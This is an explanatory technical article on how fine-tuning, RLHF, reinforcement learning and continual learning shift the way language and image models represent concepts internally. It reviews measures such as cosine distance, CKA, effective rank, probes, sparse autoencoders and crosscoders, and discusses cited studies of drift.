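# How fine-tuning, RLHF and continual learning change the way generative models represent concepts

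## What do representational drift and concept geometry mean?

Generative models are neural networks trained on large collections of text, images or other material to produce more of it. They represent a concept, such as truth, harm or a month of the year, as a pattern in the numbers they compute while processing an input, rather than as a separate entry. Concept geometry is the arrangement of these patterns: how close concepts are to each other, how widely each concept's examples scatter, and along which directions concepts differ. Developers usually train a model further after its first long training run, and each additional round changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The same sentence then produces different internal numbers. This change is called representational drift, a term from neuroscience, where it has a narrower meaning.

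### Activations, directions and clouds

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model), and each layer revises it, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation, though many papers call it a "hidden state" or "representation". It usually contains a few thousand numbers and can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

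To find a concept in that space, researchers often compute a difference of means. They collect sentences with the concept and sentences without it, record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then d, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0), so only the first number carries the concept. Multiplying a new activation by d, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how much of the concept is present. Adding a cut-off turns the score into a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. Steering changes the model's behaviour by adding d to its activations while it runs.

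The result depends heavily on the comparison group. If the harmful requests are also longer, d mixes harm with length. To avoid this problem, Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, compares a piece of Python grammar, such as the word "for" opening a loop, with the same word inside a string, a comment or a name, using 720 prompts of each kind. Averaging over the first group removes the quirks of individual prompts, and subtracting the second group's average removes the effect of the word itself, ideally leaving only its grammatical role.

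An average also hides how much a concept moves about from one sentence to the next. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, therefore treat a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context in which the word occurs. They took about 1,000 English words, placed each in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept"), then in five others that brought up its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. If r(w, τ) is the activation of word w in context τ, and τ₀ is the neutral context, the displacement of the word is

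$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

Context shifts different words in different ways. The single most important direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance in these displacements. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations are modest, at most about 0.4 in size, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

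The relations between words were much more stable. Hu and colleagues took from one model only the information about which words move alike, and used it to predict how other words would move in three models from different families. The predictions consistently beat those from shuffled or random data. The study covers 23 models, all of them base models, which have had only pretraining. The team left out later-tuned versions because tuning shifts the representations, so the study provides no evidence about drift. But it does show that a concept has no single location even when the weights are fixed, so anyone measuring drift has to use the same contexts before and after the weights change.

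### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. The weights start out random, and a language model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Image generators usually learn to remove noise from captioned pictures instead of predicting tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on a smaller, selected set of inputs paired with the desired outputs. A language model still learns to predict the next token. Developers use SFT to teach the format of a helpful answer, and their customers use it to adapt a finished model to a narrow job such as medical coding.

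Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the main model moves from its starting point.

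Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

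Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check. The model attempts a math or coding problem many times, a program checks each final answer or runs tests on the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem.

Any of these later stages can use LoRA, which reduces the number of parameters to train. LoRA freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the shorter dimension of B and A) of 16, this means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

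The usual order is pretraining, SFT, preference training by RLHF or DPO, and then RLVR, but developers repeat, mix and skip stages. Continual learning means training the same model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, typically without returning to all the old data. Its classic problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones.

### Where the term comes from

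In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start signaled whether to turn left or right for a reward. Once the mice were experts, the team followed the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for about a month. Performance stayed mostly stable, but only about 2% of the neurons that carried information about the task did so on every day that the team could identify them. Switching the region off on some trials cut performance from about 85% correct to just above chance, so the region did contribute to the task.

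Two years later, Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, used the term for ongoing changes in representations "that occur without obvious changes in behavior". One explanation is that a brain area has far more neurons than a simple task needs. For example, if a downstream area reads only the sum of two neurons' activities, y₁ and y₂, then activities of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same effect on it. The activities can drift along the line y₁ + y₂ = 4 without changing anything downstream.

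*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the mouse recordings by fitting a linear reader to one day's activity. The reader performed worse on more distant days, so some of the drift was in directions that a fixed reader uses. Modest adjustments to the reader's weights, roughly 12 to 25% per session, recovered most of the lost performance.

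The animal's input may also change between sessions. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked at the same pictures over several weeks. Their gaze patterns became less alike as the time between sessions grew. When the team dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had not looked at and fed the results to a vision network with fixed weights, the network's activations drifted too. About 100 neuroscientists met in 2023 to vote on basic claims about representational drift and reached little consensus, according to The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*. Language model researchers can avoid the problem of changing input by giving a model exactly the same tokens twice.

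### Two definitions of drift

In the strict sense, drift is a change in a network's representation of a task without a change in its performance on that task. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, which keeps the requirement of stable performance from neuroscience. The change must also accumulate rather than reverse, which separates drift from noise. If performance rises or falls, the change is called learning or forgetting, so catastrophic forgetting is not drift under this definition, however far the activations move.

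Papers on language models mostly use "drift" more loosely, for any change in the activations that a model gives to the same inputs. In a typical example, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracks the directions of several alignment concepts under SFT and RLVR, and reports that they shift along with the model's behaviour. Those shifts would not count as drift under the strict definition, because the behaviour changes too. Below, "drift" has the loose sense, and "strict drift" refers to cases where performance stays level.

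Such cases exist in language models. Wilam followed 169 Python constructs through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model. For the 16 constructs whose grammar dictates a next token, the model's error in predicting that token had stopped falling after the first 4% of training. But the set of neurons responding most strongly to each of the 169 constructs was still changing at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). At the end of training, deleting the current set raised the error clearly more than deleting random neurons did. Deleting the neurons that had made up the set at the 4% mark had an effect too small to distinguish from that of deleting random ones.

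Even this example does not clearly fit the definition. Performance was level only at the places Wilam tested, while the model's error on its training text as a whole kept falling. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% later returned to it, but no set ever reassembled as a whole, so whether the change counts as non-reverting depends on whether one follows single neurons or the group. The evidence also comes from one training run of one model. Any claim of strict drift must name the task on which performance stayed level, because an update can leave mathematics scores unchanged while changing which requests the model refuses.

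### Four ways for concepts to move

We can picture the activation space as a flat sheet of paper with three round clouds of points on it, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The "cat" cloud is centred at (1, 1), "dog" at (2, 1) and "lorry" at (5, 5), so cat and dog are 1 unit apart, and dog and lorry are 5 units apart.

All the clouds may shift together. If we add (3, −2) to every point, cat moves to (4, −1) and dog to (5, −1). The arrow from cat to dog doesn't change, and neither does the distance between any two points.

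The whole sheet may also rotate. After a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin, cat is at (−1, 1) and dog is at (−1, 2). The distances are again unchanged, but the arrow from cat to dog now points up the page instead of across it. A probe that used the first coordinate to tell the two apart no longer works, because that coordinate is now −1 for both. A new probe on the second coordinate works as well as the old one did. Some drift in the brain may also be of this kind. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes theoretical work in which noisy learning rotates the activity patterns together and preserves their structure.

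A single cloud may spread or shrink. If the centres stay fixed but the standard deviation of cat grows from 0.3 to 0.8, the share of cats on the wrong side of a line halfway between cat and dog rises from about 5% to about 27%. The difference of means stays the same, so anyone who looked only at the concept direction would see no change.

Finally, the concepts may rearrange. If dog moves to (5, 4), it lies 5 units from cat and 1 from lorry. Dogs are now easier to tell apart from cats but harder to tell apart from lorries.

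Shifts and rotations preserve every distance, so they cannot by themselves make two concepts harder to distinguish at that layer. Spreading and rearrangement can, because distinguishing them depends on the gap between their two clouds relative to the clouds' width. Enlarging the whole sheet, clouds included, leaves that ratio unchanged. A rotation can still garble the model's output, because later layers apply their own weights to the activations, unless those layers change to match or the movement lies in a direction that doesn't affect them, like the difference between y₁ and y₂ above.

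Actual training mixes these movements. *Capsule Lens* (2026) separately measures how far a concept's axis turns and how much its span grows or shrinks during PPO training. After 200 steps, the axes of all the plotted concepts in one late layer had turned by similar amounts, equivalent to about 11 to 15 degrees, but the spans of "greeting" and "breakfast" had grown while those of "police" and "electric" had shrunk. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) has an example of rearrangement, in which ordinary SFT moved entities absent from the new training data and also changed their neighbourhoods, so they had not simply moved as a block.

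### Two snapshots or a whole series

Most studies of drift use endpoint comparisons, which compare a model before and after training. For instance, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and finds that a similarity score with a maximum of 1 drops to 0.40 after fine-tuning. The score ignores shifts, rotations and uniform enlargement, so the drop must reflect some other change in the geometry.

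Comparing two snapshots shows only the net change between them. A direction that turned 40 degrees during SFT and 30 degrees back during preference training would appear to have turned by 10. If several stages lie between the snapshots, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the change. It also cannot establish strict drift, which requires performance to stay level throughout and the movement not to reverse.

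Longitudinal measurement applies the same measure to successive checkpoints of one model, as *Capsule Lens* does over the PPO steps and Wilam does over 35 checkpoints of pretraining. This can show when a change began and whether it reversed, but the spacing of the checkpoints can distort the results. In Wilam's data, the last checkpoints were closer together, so less changed between them, which made twelve constructs at first appear to settle late in training. A series can also start too late. By Wilam's first checkpoint, after only 0.2% of training, nearly all the constructs had already concentrated in a small share of the neurons, so the data don't show how that happened.

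## How is drift measured, and what can each measure miss?

Researchers measure drift by running the same inputs through two checkpoints and computing a number that compares the two sets of activations. There are many such measures, and each ignores some kinds of change by design. Two teams using different measures could therefore both be right about the same update, even if one reported that the representations barely moved and the other that they moved a great deal.

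In the formulas below, $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the same layer's activations for input $i$ before and after the update.

### How far the activations move

Relative root-mean-square (RMS) change divides the size of the movement by the size of the original activations:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lVert h'_i - h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2}}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the activations moved by about a tenth of their own typical length. Cosine distance looks only at angles:

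$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, h'_i)$$

This distance is 0 if every activation still points the same way, and 1 if they have turned by a right angle. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) used it to compare Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO. Across 400 prompts, the distance rose from 0.013 at the first layer to 0.51 at the last of 28 layers.

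Neither formula takes concepts into account, so adding the same vector to every activation generally raises both numbers, even though it leaves the concept geometry intact. Doubling every activation gives an RMS change of 1 but a cosine distance of 0. Averaging also dilutes local changes. If the activations for 1% of the inputs rotate by 90 degrees and the rest don't change, the average cosine distance is 0.01.

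Drift measurements are easier to interpret alongside a comparison run. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tracks cosine distance at layer 14 for entities the model already knew that were absent from the training data. The distance reached about 5% within one pass through the data in every condition, even when the new facts concerned random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". When the invented places had realistic names, it rose to about 11%. Nearly half of that 11% therefore probably came from learning the question format, but anyone with only the realistic-name run would have attributed all of it to the new facts.

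### Whether a concept keeps its direction

A more specific measure is the cosine between a concept direction before the update, $d$, and the direction computed in the same way afterwards, $d'$:

$$\cos(d,d') = \frac{d\cdot d'}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert}$$

Nabi's concept was the difference between mathematics problems, a proxy for reasoning, and trivia questions, a proxy for factual recall. The cosine averaged 0.453 across layers and fell as low as 0.17. Using probe weights instead of differences of means gave almost the same average, 0.445.

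Comparing these values with 1 may overstate the change, because two ways of estimating the direction disagree even within the original model. There, the difference of means and the probe weights had an average cosine of only about 0.85, falling to about 0.73 near layer 15. When two groups lie very far apart, many directions separate them perfectly, and each method gives a different one. The before-and-after cosine was also lowest near layer 15, so some of the apparent turn there, though hardly all of it, may arise because the data don't determine a single direction.

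The direction cosine and the cosine distance both show the least change in the early layers, and Nabi reads the two measures as agreeing. But the cosine distance shows that the activations as a whole moved most in the last layer, while the direction cosine shows that the concept direction turned most in the middle of the network and partly recovered after that.

The direction cosine ignores length. If harmful and harmless requests move towards each other along the line that joins them, the cosine stays at 1 until they meet. *Capsule Lens* avoids this problem by measuring a concept's span separately from its axis. The old direction can also still separate the two groups when the cosine is low. Suppose two round clouds lie 10 standard deviations apart and the new direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the old one. The clouds are still 4.5 standard deviations apart along the old direction, so a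 suitable cut-off misclassifies only about 1% of examples. If the clouds were 2 standard deviations apart, using the old direction instead of the new one would raise the error from 16% to 33%.

### Comparing every pair of inputs

Another approach compares which inputs the model represents similarly before and after an update, regardless of where their activations lie. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, records the similarity or distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in a table, makes a second table after the update, and correlates the entries of the two.

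Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input, holding the old activations, and let $Y$ hold the new ones, with the mean of each column subtracted. The table $XX^{\mathsf T}$ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed the score

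$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$, so CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations doesn't change their dot products, and a uniform enlargement cancels out of the fraction, so CKA ignores both.

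Centered kernel alignment (CKA) responds to uneven stretching of a representation. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this because they had proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Many drift studies meet that condition, since language models have thousands of neurons per layer and the studies use only a few hundred prompts.

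CKA's main weakness for studying concepts is that the directions with the most variation dominate it. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes tests that disturb principal components, the directions along which the inputs vary, one at a time. The effect on CKA grew with the square of the component's variance, so a component with a tenth of another's variance had about a hundredth of the effect. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which deleting components cut a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent while CKA similarity stayed high. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA also failed to track errors on unfamiliar data. Orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best lines up two sets of activations and measures the remaining distance,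 did well on most of the same tests.

CKA can also raise false alarms. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, moving a single input in one of two identical representations can push their CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. Irrelevant noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a limit for comparing a representation with a copy that also carries strong noise. If the original spans $k$ dimensions and there are $P$ inputs, CKA cannot be much above $\sqrt{k/P}$, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can change when an update distorts all the distances between inputs but keeps their order. A version of representational similarity analysis that correlates only the ranks of the distances would not change.

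The usual CKA formula gives scores that are too high when there are few inputs. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with 100 rows and 4,096 columns, have an expected CKA of about 0.98. With so many columns, the rows in each table are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the two tables of dot products look alike. An uncorrected CKA of 0.98 on 100 prompts is therefore almost no evidence of stability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the inputs to find the score that chance alone would give, and the result closely matches an existing analytical correction. Even so, *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and that estimating the scale of a representation makes the error worse in small samples.

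Researchers sometimes also want to know whether training has squeezed the activations into fewer dimensions. Effective rank measures this. If $p_k$ is the share of the total variance along principal component $k$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the components' shares of variance, estimates how many components a representation uses. It is 4 for four components with equal variance, but about 1.2 if one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each. Two concepts could swap components without changing it. It can also fall when variance grows along one direction and stays the same along the others.

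### Old probes and new ones

A frozen probe keeps the weights and cut-off that researchers fitted on the old checkpoint. For a refitted probe, they train new ones on the new checkpoint's activations for the same labelled inputs. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the concept has moved but is still readable. If both fail, the concept has become harder to read with a linear probe, at least at that layer.

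A common score for probes is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Nabi's refitted probe scored 1.00 both before and after GRPO, so the two kinds of prompt remained distinguishable. Nabi did not run the old probe on the new model, so the low cosine between the old and new directions is only indirect evidence that the old probe would have failed.

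A refitted probe uses anything that correlates with the label. In Nabi's first dataset, prompt length alone identified the kind of prompt about 96.5% of the time. Matching the lengths reduced that accuracy to 65%, but a classifier given only word frequencies still reached 96%. The probe with the perfect score may therefore have relied largely on the vocabulary of mathematics and trivia, which should survive almost any update. A perfect score can also hide a moderate loss of separation, because two clusters of activations could go from 20 standard deviations apart to 8 without the probe making a mistake.

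Comparing each model's best layer is also complicated, because training can change which layer is best. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. They tested Llama-3.2-3B before and after training with KTO, a preference method that learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. The best probe's accuracy rose from 84% to 96%, but the best layer moved from 11 to 24. The 12-point gain therefore reflects a difference in layer as well as in weights.

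### Two invented updates

Two small examples show how much the measures' results can differ. In the first, two groups of activations lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the update rotates all the activations by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1).

In the second example, the first number in each activation encodes the topic, 10 for chemistry and −10 for cooking. The second number encodes whether the request is harmful (1) or harmless (−1). All four combinations are equally common, and both numbers have random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3. The update moves the average of the second number from 1 to 0.1 for harmful requests and from −1 to −0.1 for harmless ones, and changes nothing else.

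| Measure | Rotation | Harmful and harmless move closer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative RMS change | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| Cosine distance | 1 | about 0.004 |
| Cosine of old and new concept directions | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | above 0.999 |
| Effective rank | 1, unchanged | 1.06 to 1.01 |
| Refitted probe, accuracy | 100%, unchanged | over 99.9% to 63% |
| Frozen probe, accuracy | 100% to 50% | over 99.9% to 63% |

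After the rotation, the old probe fails but a new one succeeds, as with the quarter turn of the cat and dog clouds. CKA stays at 1 because the rotation doesn't change the dot products, which are 1 within a group and −1 between groups.

After the second update, no linear probe can still sort the requests reliably. Yet the activations have hardly moved on average, the concept direction is the same, and CKA is almost exactly 1 because the topic accounts for about 99% of the variance. The choice of inputs matters here as much as the formula. CKA drops to about 0.3 if we compute it on the chemistry requests alone.

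### Reading features through a frozen dictionary

All the concept measures so far need labelled examples, so they can only follow concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds candidate directions without labels. It turns an activation $x$ into a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the few that remain:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

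TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, and researchers infer what the feature means from the text that activates it.

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint doesn't give comparable results, because each one numbers its features arbitrarily. To solve this problem, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations pooled from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and its later reinforcement learning checkpoints. They then froze the SAE and ran every checkpoint through it. It had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. The drift of feature $f$ over $N$ inputs is the change in its average activation:

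$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z'_{i,f} - z_{i,f}\big)$$

A positive value means training strengthened the feature. Values depend on the dictionary and the run, so they are hard to compare across analyses. When Du and colleagues compared layers, the largest drift at layer 27 was 0.060, but when they compared training runs, a single feature drifted by as much as 0.81.

A frozen SAE can exaggerate change, partly because of its cut-off. If an SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features, a feature that slips from 32nd place to 33rd drops to zero, even though the underlying activation has hardly changed. Rotating or shifting the whole space can also scramble the features. Applying the SAE to a layer it wasn't trained on can add change that didn't come from training the model. Sinha and colleagues trained an SAE on each starting model and applied it to the tuned versions, both at its own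 layer and at the layer where the tuned model's probe worked best. Only the same-layer readings isolate the effect of training. For Llama after KTO, the other reading came from applying an SAE trained on layer 11 to activations from layer 24.

Other changes don't show up in the features at all. Du and colleagues' dictionary left about 52% of the variance unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end. The small rise suggests that the dictionary fit the later checkpoints almost as well, but it would still miss any change confined to the unexplained variance. An SAE trained only on the old model may also have no feature for something the new model learned, which was one reason for pooling the checkpoints. Finally, $\Delta_f$ is an average, so it is zero for a feature that grows on half the inputs and shrinks equally on the other half.

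The features found also depend on the type of SAE. When Du and colleagues trained several types on the same activations, the strengthened features from different sparse designs matched with a cosine similarity of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 for random directions but far below 1. Broadly the same kinds of feature rose and fell across designs.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. It reads each input's activations from both models, describes them with one shared list of features, and rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder. Every feature therefore has two directions, $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$. Their relative lengths and the angle between them describe how the feature differs between the models:

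$$\rho = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{old}}\cdot w_{\text{new}}}{\lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

The share of decoder norm, ρ, is near 0 for a feature that matters only in the old model, near 1 for one that matters only in the new model, and 0.5 when the feature's two decoder vectors are equally long. The angle θ measures how far the feature has rotated. In the rotation example, an ideal crosscoder would give every feature a ρ of 0.5 and a θ of 90 degrees. This would identify the features as shared, which a frozen SAE could not do.

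Sorting features into "old only", "shared" and "new only" requires cut-offs, and the choice of cut-offs can decide the result. Sinha and colleagues fitted them separately for each of 18 combinations of model and training method, using "base" models that were already tuned to follow instructions. In 17 of the 18, features above 0.5 counted as "new only". At 0.5, a feature's decoder vectors for the two models have the same length, so a feature only slightly stronger in the tuned model could be classed as "new only". Between 94% and 97% of the features in each crosscoder were also dead (they never fired), so the percentages describe only the 3% to 6% that remained. The training objective can also produce features that wrongly appear to belong to one model.

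A crosscoder, like an SAE, misses whatever it fails to reconstruct. Sinha and colleagues' crosscoders explained between 69% and 91% of the variance. They also averaged three neighbouring layers and used only the last token of each prompt, so they could detect a change at another token only if it affected the activations at the last one. A crosscoder trained on two checkpoints compares only those two checkpoints, not the stages of training between them.

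### Controls

A drift measure that uses the same inputs at every checkpoint can't use each checkpoint's own answers, because those change along with the weights. If training teaches a model to break its answers into more lines, a feature for line breaks will fire more often on those answers, even if the model represents a line break exactly as before. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring drift on the last token of fixed prompts. They used generated text for a separate task, working out what the features meant.

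A direction cosine is hard to interpret without an estimate of its noise, so researchers should also estimate each direction more than once within a checkpoint, for example from two halves of the data. The agreement between the halves shows how much of the before-and-after difference is sampling noise. That noise can be large. Suppose two round clouds in 1,024 dimensions have centres 3 standard deviations apart. If we draw 200 examples from each, compute the difference of means, and then repeat this with fresh examples, the two directions have an expected cosine of only about 0.47. That is close to Nabi's 0.453, even though the clouds haven't changed. This example doesn't explain Nabi's result, because Nabi used the same examples at both checkpoints and the groups were much further apart. Real activations are also less evenly spread than these clouds.

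Random directions provide a baseline for the low end of the scale. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.03 of zero, so even Nabi's lowest value, 0.17, shows that the new direction is still partly aligned with the old one. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so random directions drawn with the same uneven spread are a stricter baseline. For probes, the baseline is shuffled labels, on which Nabi's probe scored at chance (49%).

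Repeating the training with different random seeds shows which changes come from the method and which are particular to one run. This takes a lot of compute, and few studies do it properly. Du and colleagues compared runs that used different algorithms and data. The drifts of all the features had an average rank correlation of 0.42 across algorithms, but this number can't separate the effect of the algorithm from random variation between runs. Nabi had only one trained checkpoint, so could not measure that variation.

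All of these measures describe activations, but a model may not use what they detect. Steering tests whether it does. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, close to the fully trained model's 17.5%. Random directions produced no such peak, and at twice the strength the share fell to zero. In an earlier version of the analysis, Du and colleagues had steered only too strongly and ignored format when grading, and they wrongly concluded that these features did nothing useful. Adding features can also have little effect even when the trained model relies on them. Removing a set of arithmetic features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%, yet adding the same features to the starting model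 recovered only a small part of what training had gained.

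## How much do concepts move at each stage of training?

Pretraining moves concepts by far the most. In the models where researchers have compared the later stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifts concepts the most, and preference training after it barely rotates the same concept directions any further. Results for reinforcement learning range from almost no movement to a great deal, depending on the run and the measure.

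The evidence comes from a small group of models, because few developers release the checkpoints that a longitudinal study needs. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted 154 public pretraining checkpoints for EleutherAI's Pythia models and roughly 1,450 for AI2's OLMo, but found none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3.

### Effective dimension

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions OLMo-2 and Pythia use as pretraining goes on. The team, several of whom work at Google, ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's activation for the last token of each passage. From these they computed the effective rank and measured how quickly the variance falls from one principal component to the next. If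 $\sigma_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th largest component, then roughly

$$\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A higher α therefore goes with a lower effective rank.

The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. The rank collapsed during the phase Li and colleagues call warmup, while the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) was still increasing. Models in this phase produce repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt.

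The rank then grew to two to three times its size in an "entropy-seeking" phase. To find out what the models were learning, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup method, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts the token that followed it there. On trivia questions, that run was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so agreement with the lookup mostly reflects memory for short phrases. Pythia's agreement with the lookup peaked towards the end of the entropy-seeking phase.

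In the "compression-seeking" phase that followed, variance concentrated in the leading components and the rank fell. Agreement with the lookup levelled off, while accuracy on the trivia questions rose sharply. OLMo-2 7B then went through more rounds of expansion and compression.

The team reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model, a linear network that sorts inputs into classes. This required some classes to be much more common than others, and the network to have fewer dimensions than classes. Language models also meet both conditions, with tokens as the classes. Training separates the common classes first. Directions grow in proportion to their current size, so by the time the rare classes separate, most of the new information goes into directions that are already large, and the effective rank falls. The compression phase disappeared when the team made all classes equally common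 or gave the network enough dimensions.

The smaller components of a model's activations can still hold information after effective rank falls. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest components of OLMo-2 7B's activations, its accuracy on science questions dropped from 97% to 15.5%. When they deleted only those ten, accuracy was still 96.6%.

For the later stages, Li and colleagues switched to Tülu 3.1, a chat model that AI2 made from Llama 3.1 8B by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, and fell steadily during RLVR. The team points out that the DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used for image models, which separate matching from non-matching examples and also raise the effective rank.

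The fall during RLVR coincided with a narrower range of answers. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better on competition mathematics than the DPO model it started from when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256.

Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion during SFT comes from memorising the training examples, which makes the model less robust. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different points in its pretraining. Later starting points gave a better fit to the fine-tuning data but a worse fit to a related dataset. The experiment varied the amount of pretraining, not the expansion during SFT, so it doesn't show whether the expansion does any harm. The team describes its findings as mainly correlational.

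Despite the paper's title, no single model goes through all the stages in it, because Tülu's base model is neither OLMo-2 nor Pythia. The results show whether effective rank rises or falls at each stage, but not how the expansion during SFT compares in size with the one during pretraining. Effective rank also doesn't identify which concepts moved.

### How features form

Xu and colleagues followed individual features through pretraining with a series of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method they call SAE-Track. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint and started each later SAE from the previous one's weights, so a feature normally keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next. Each later SAE needed less than a twentieth of the usual training.

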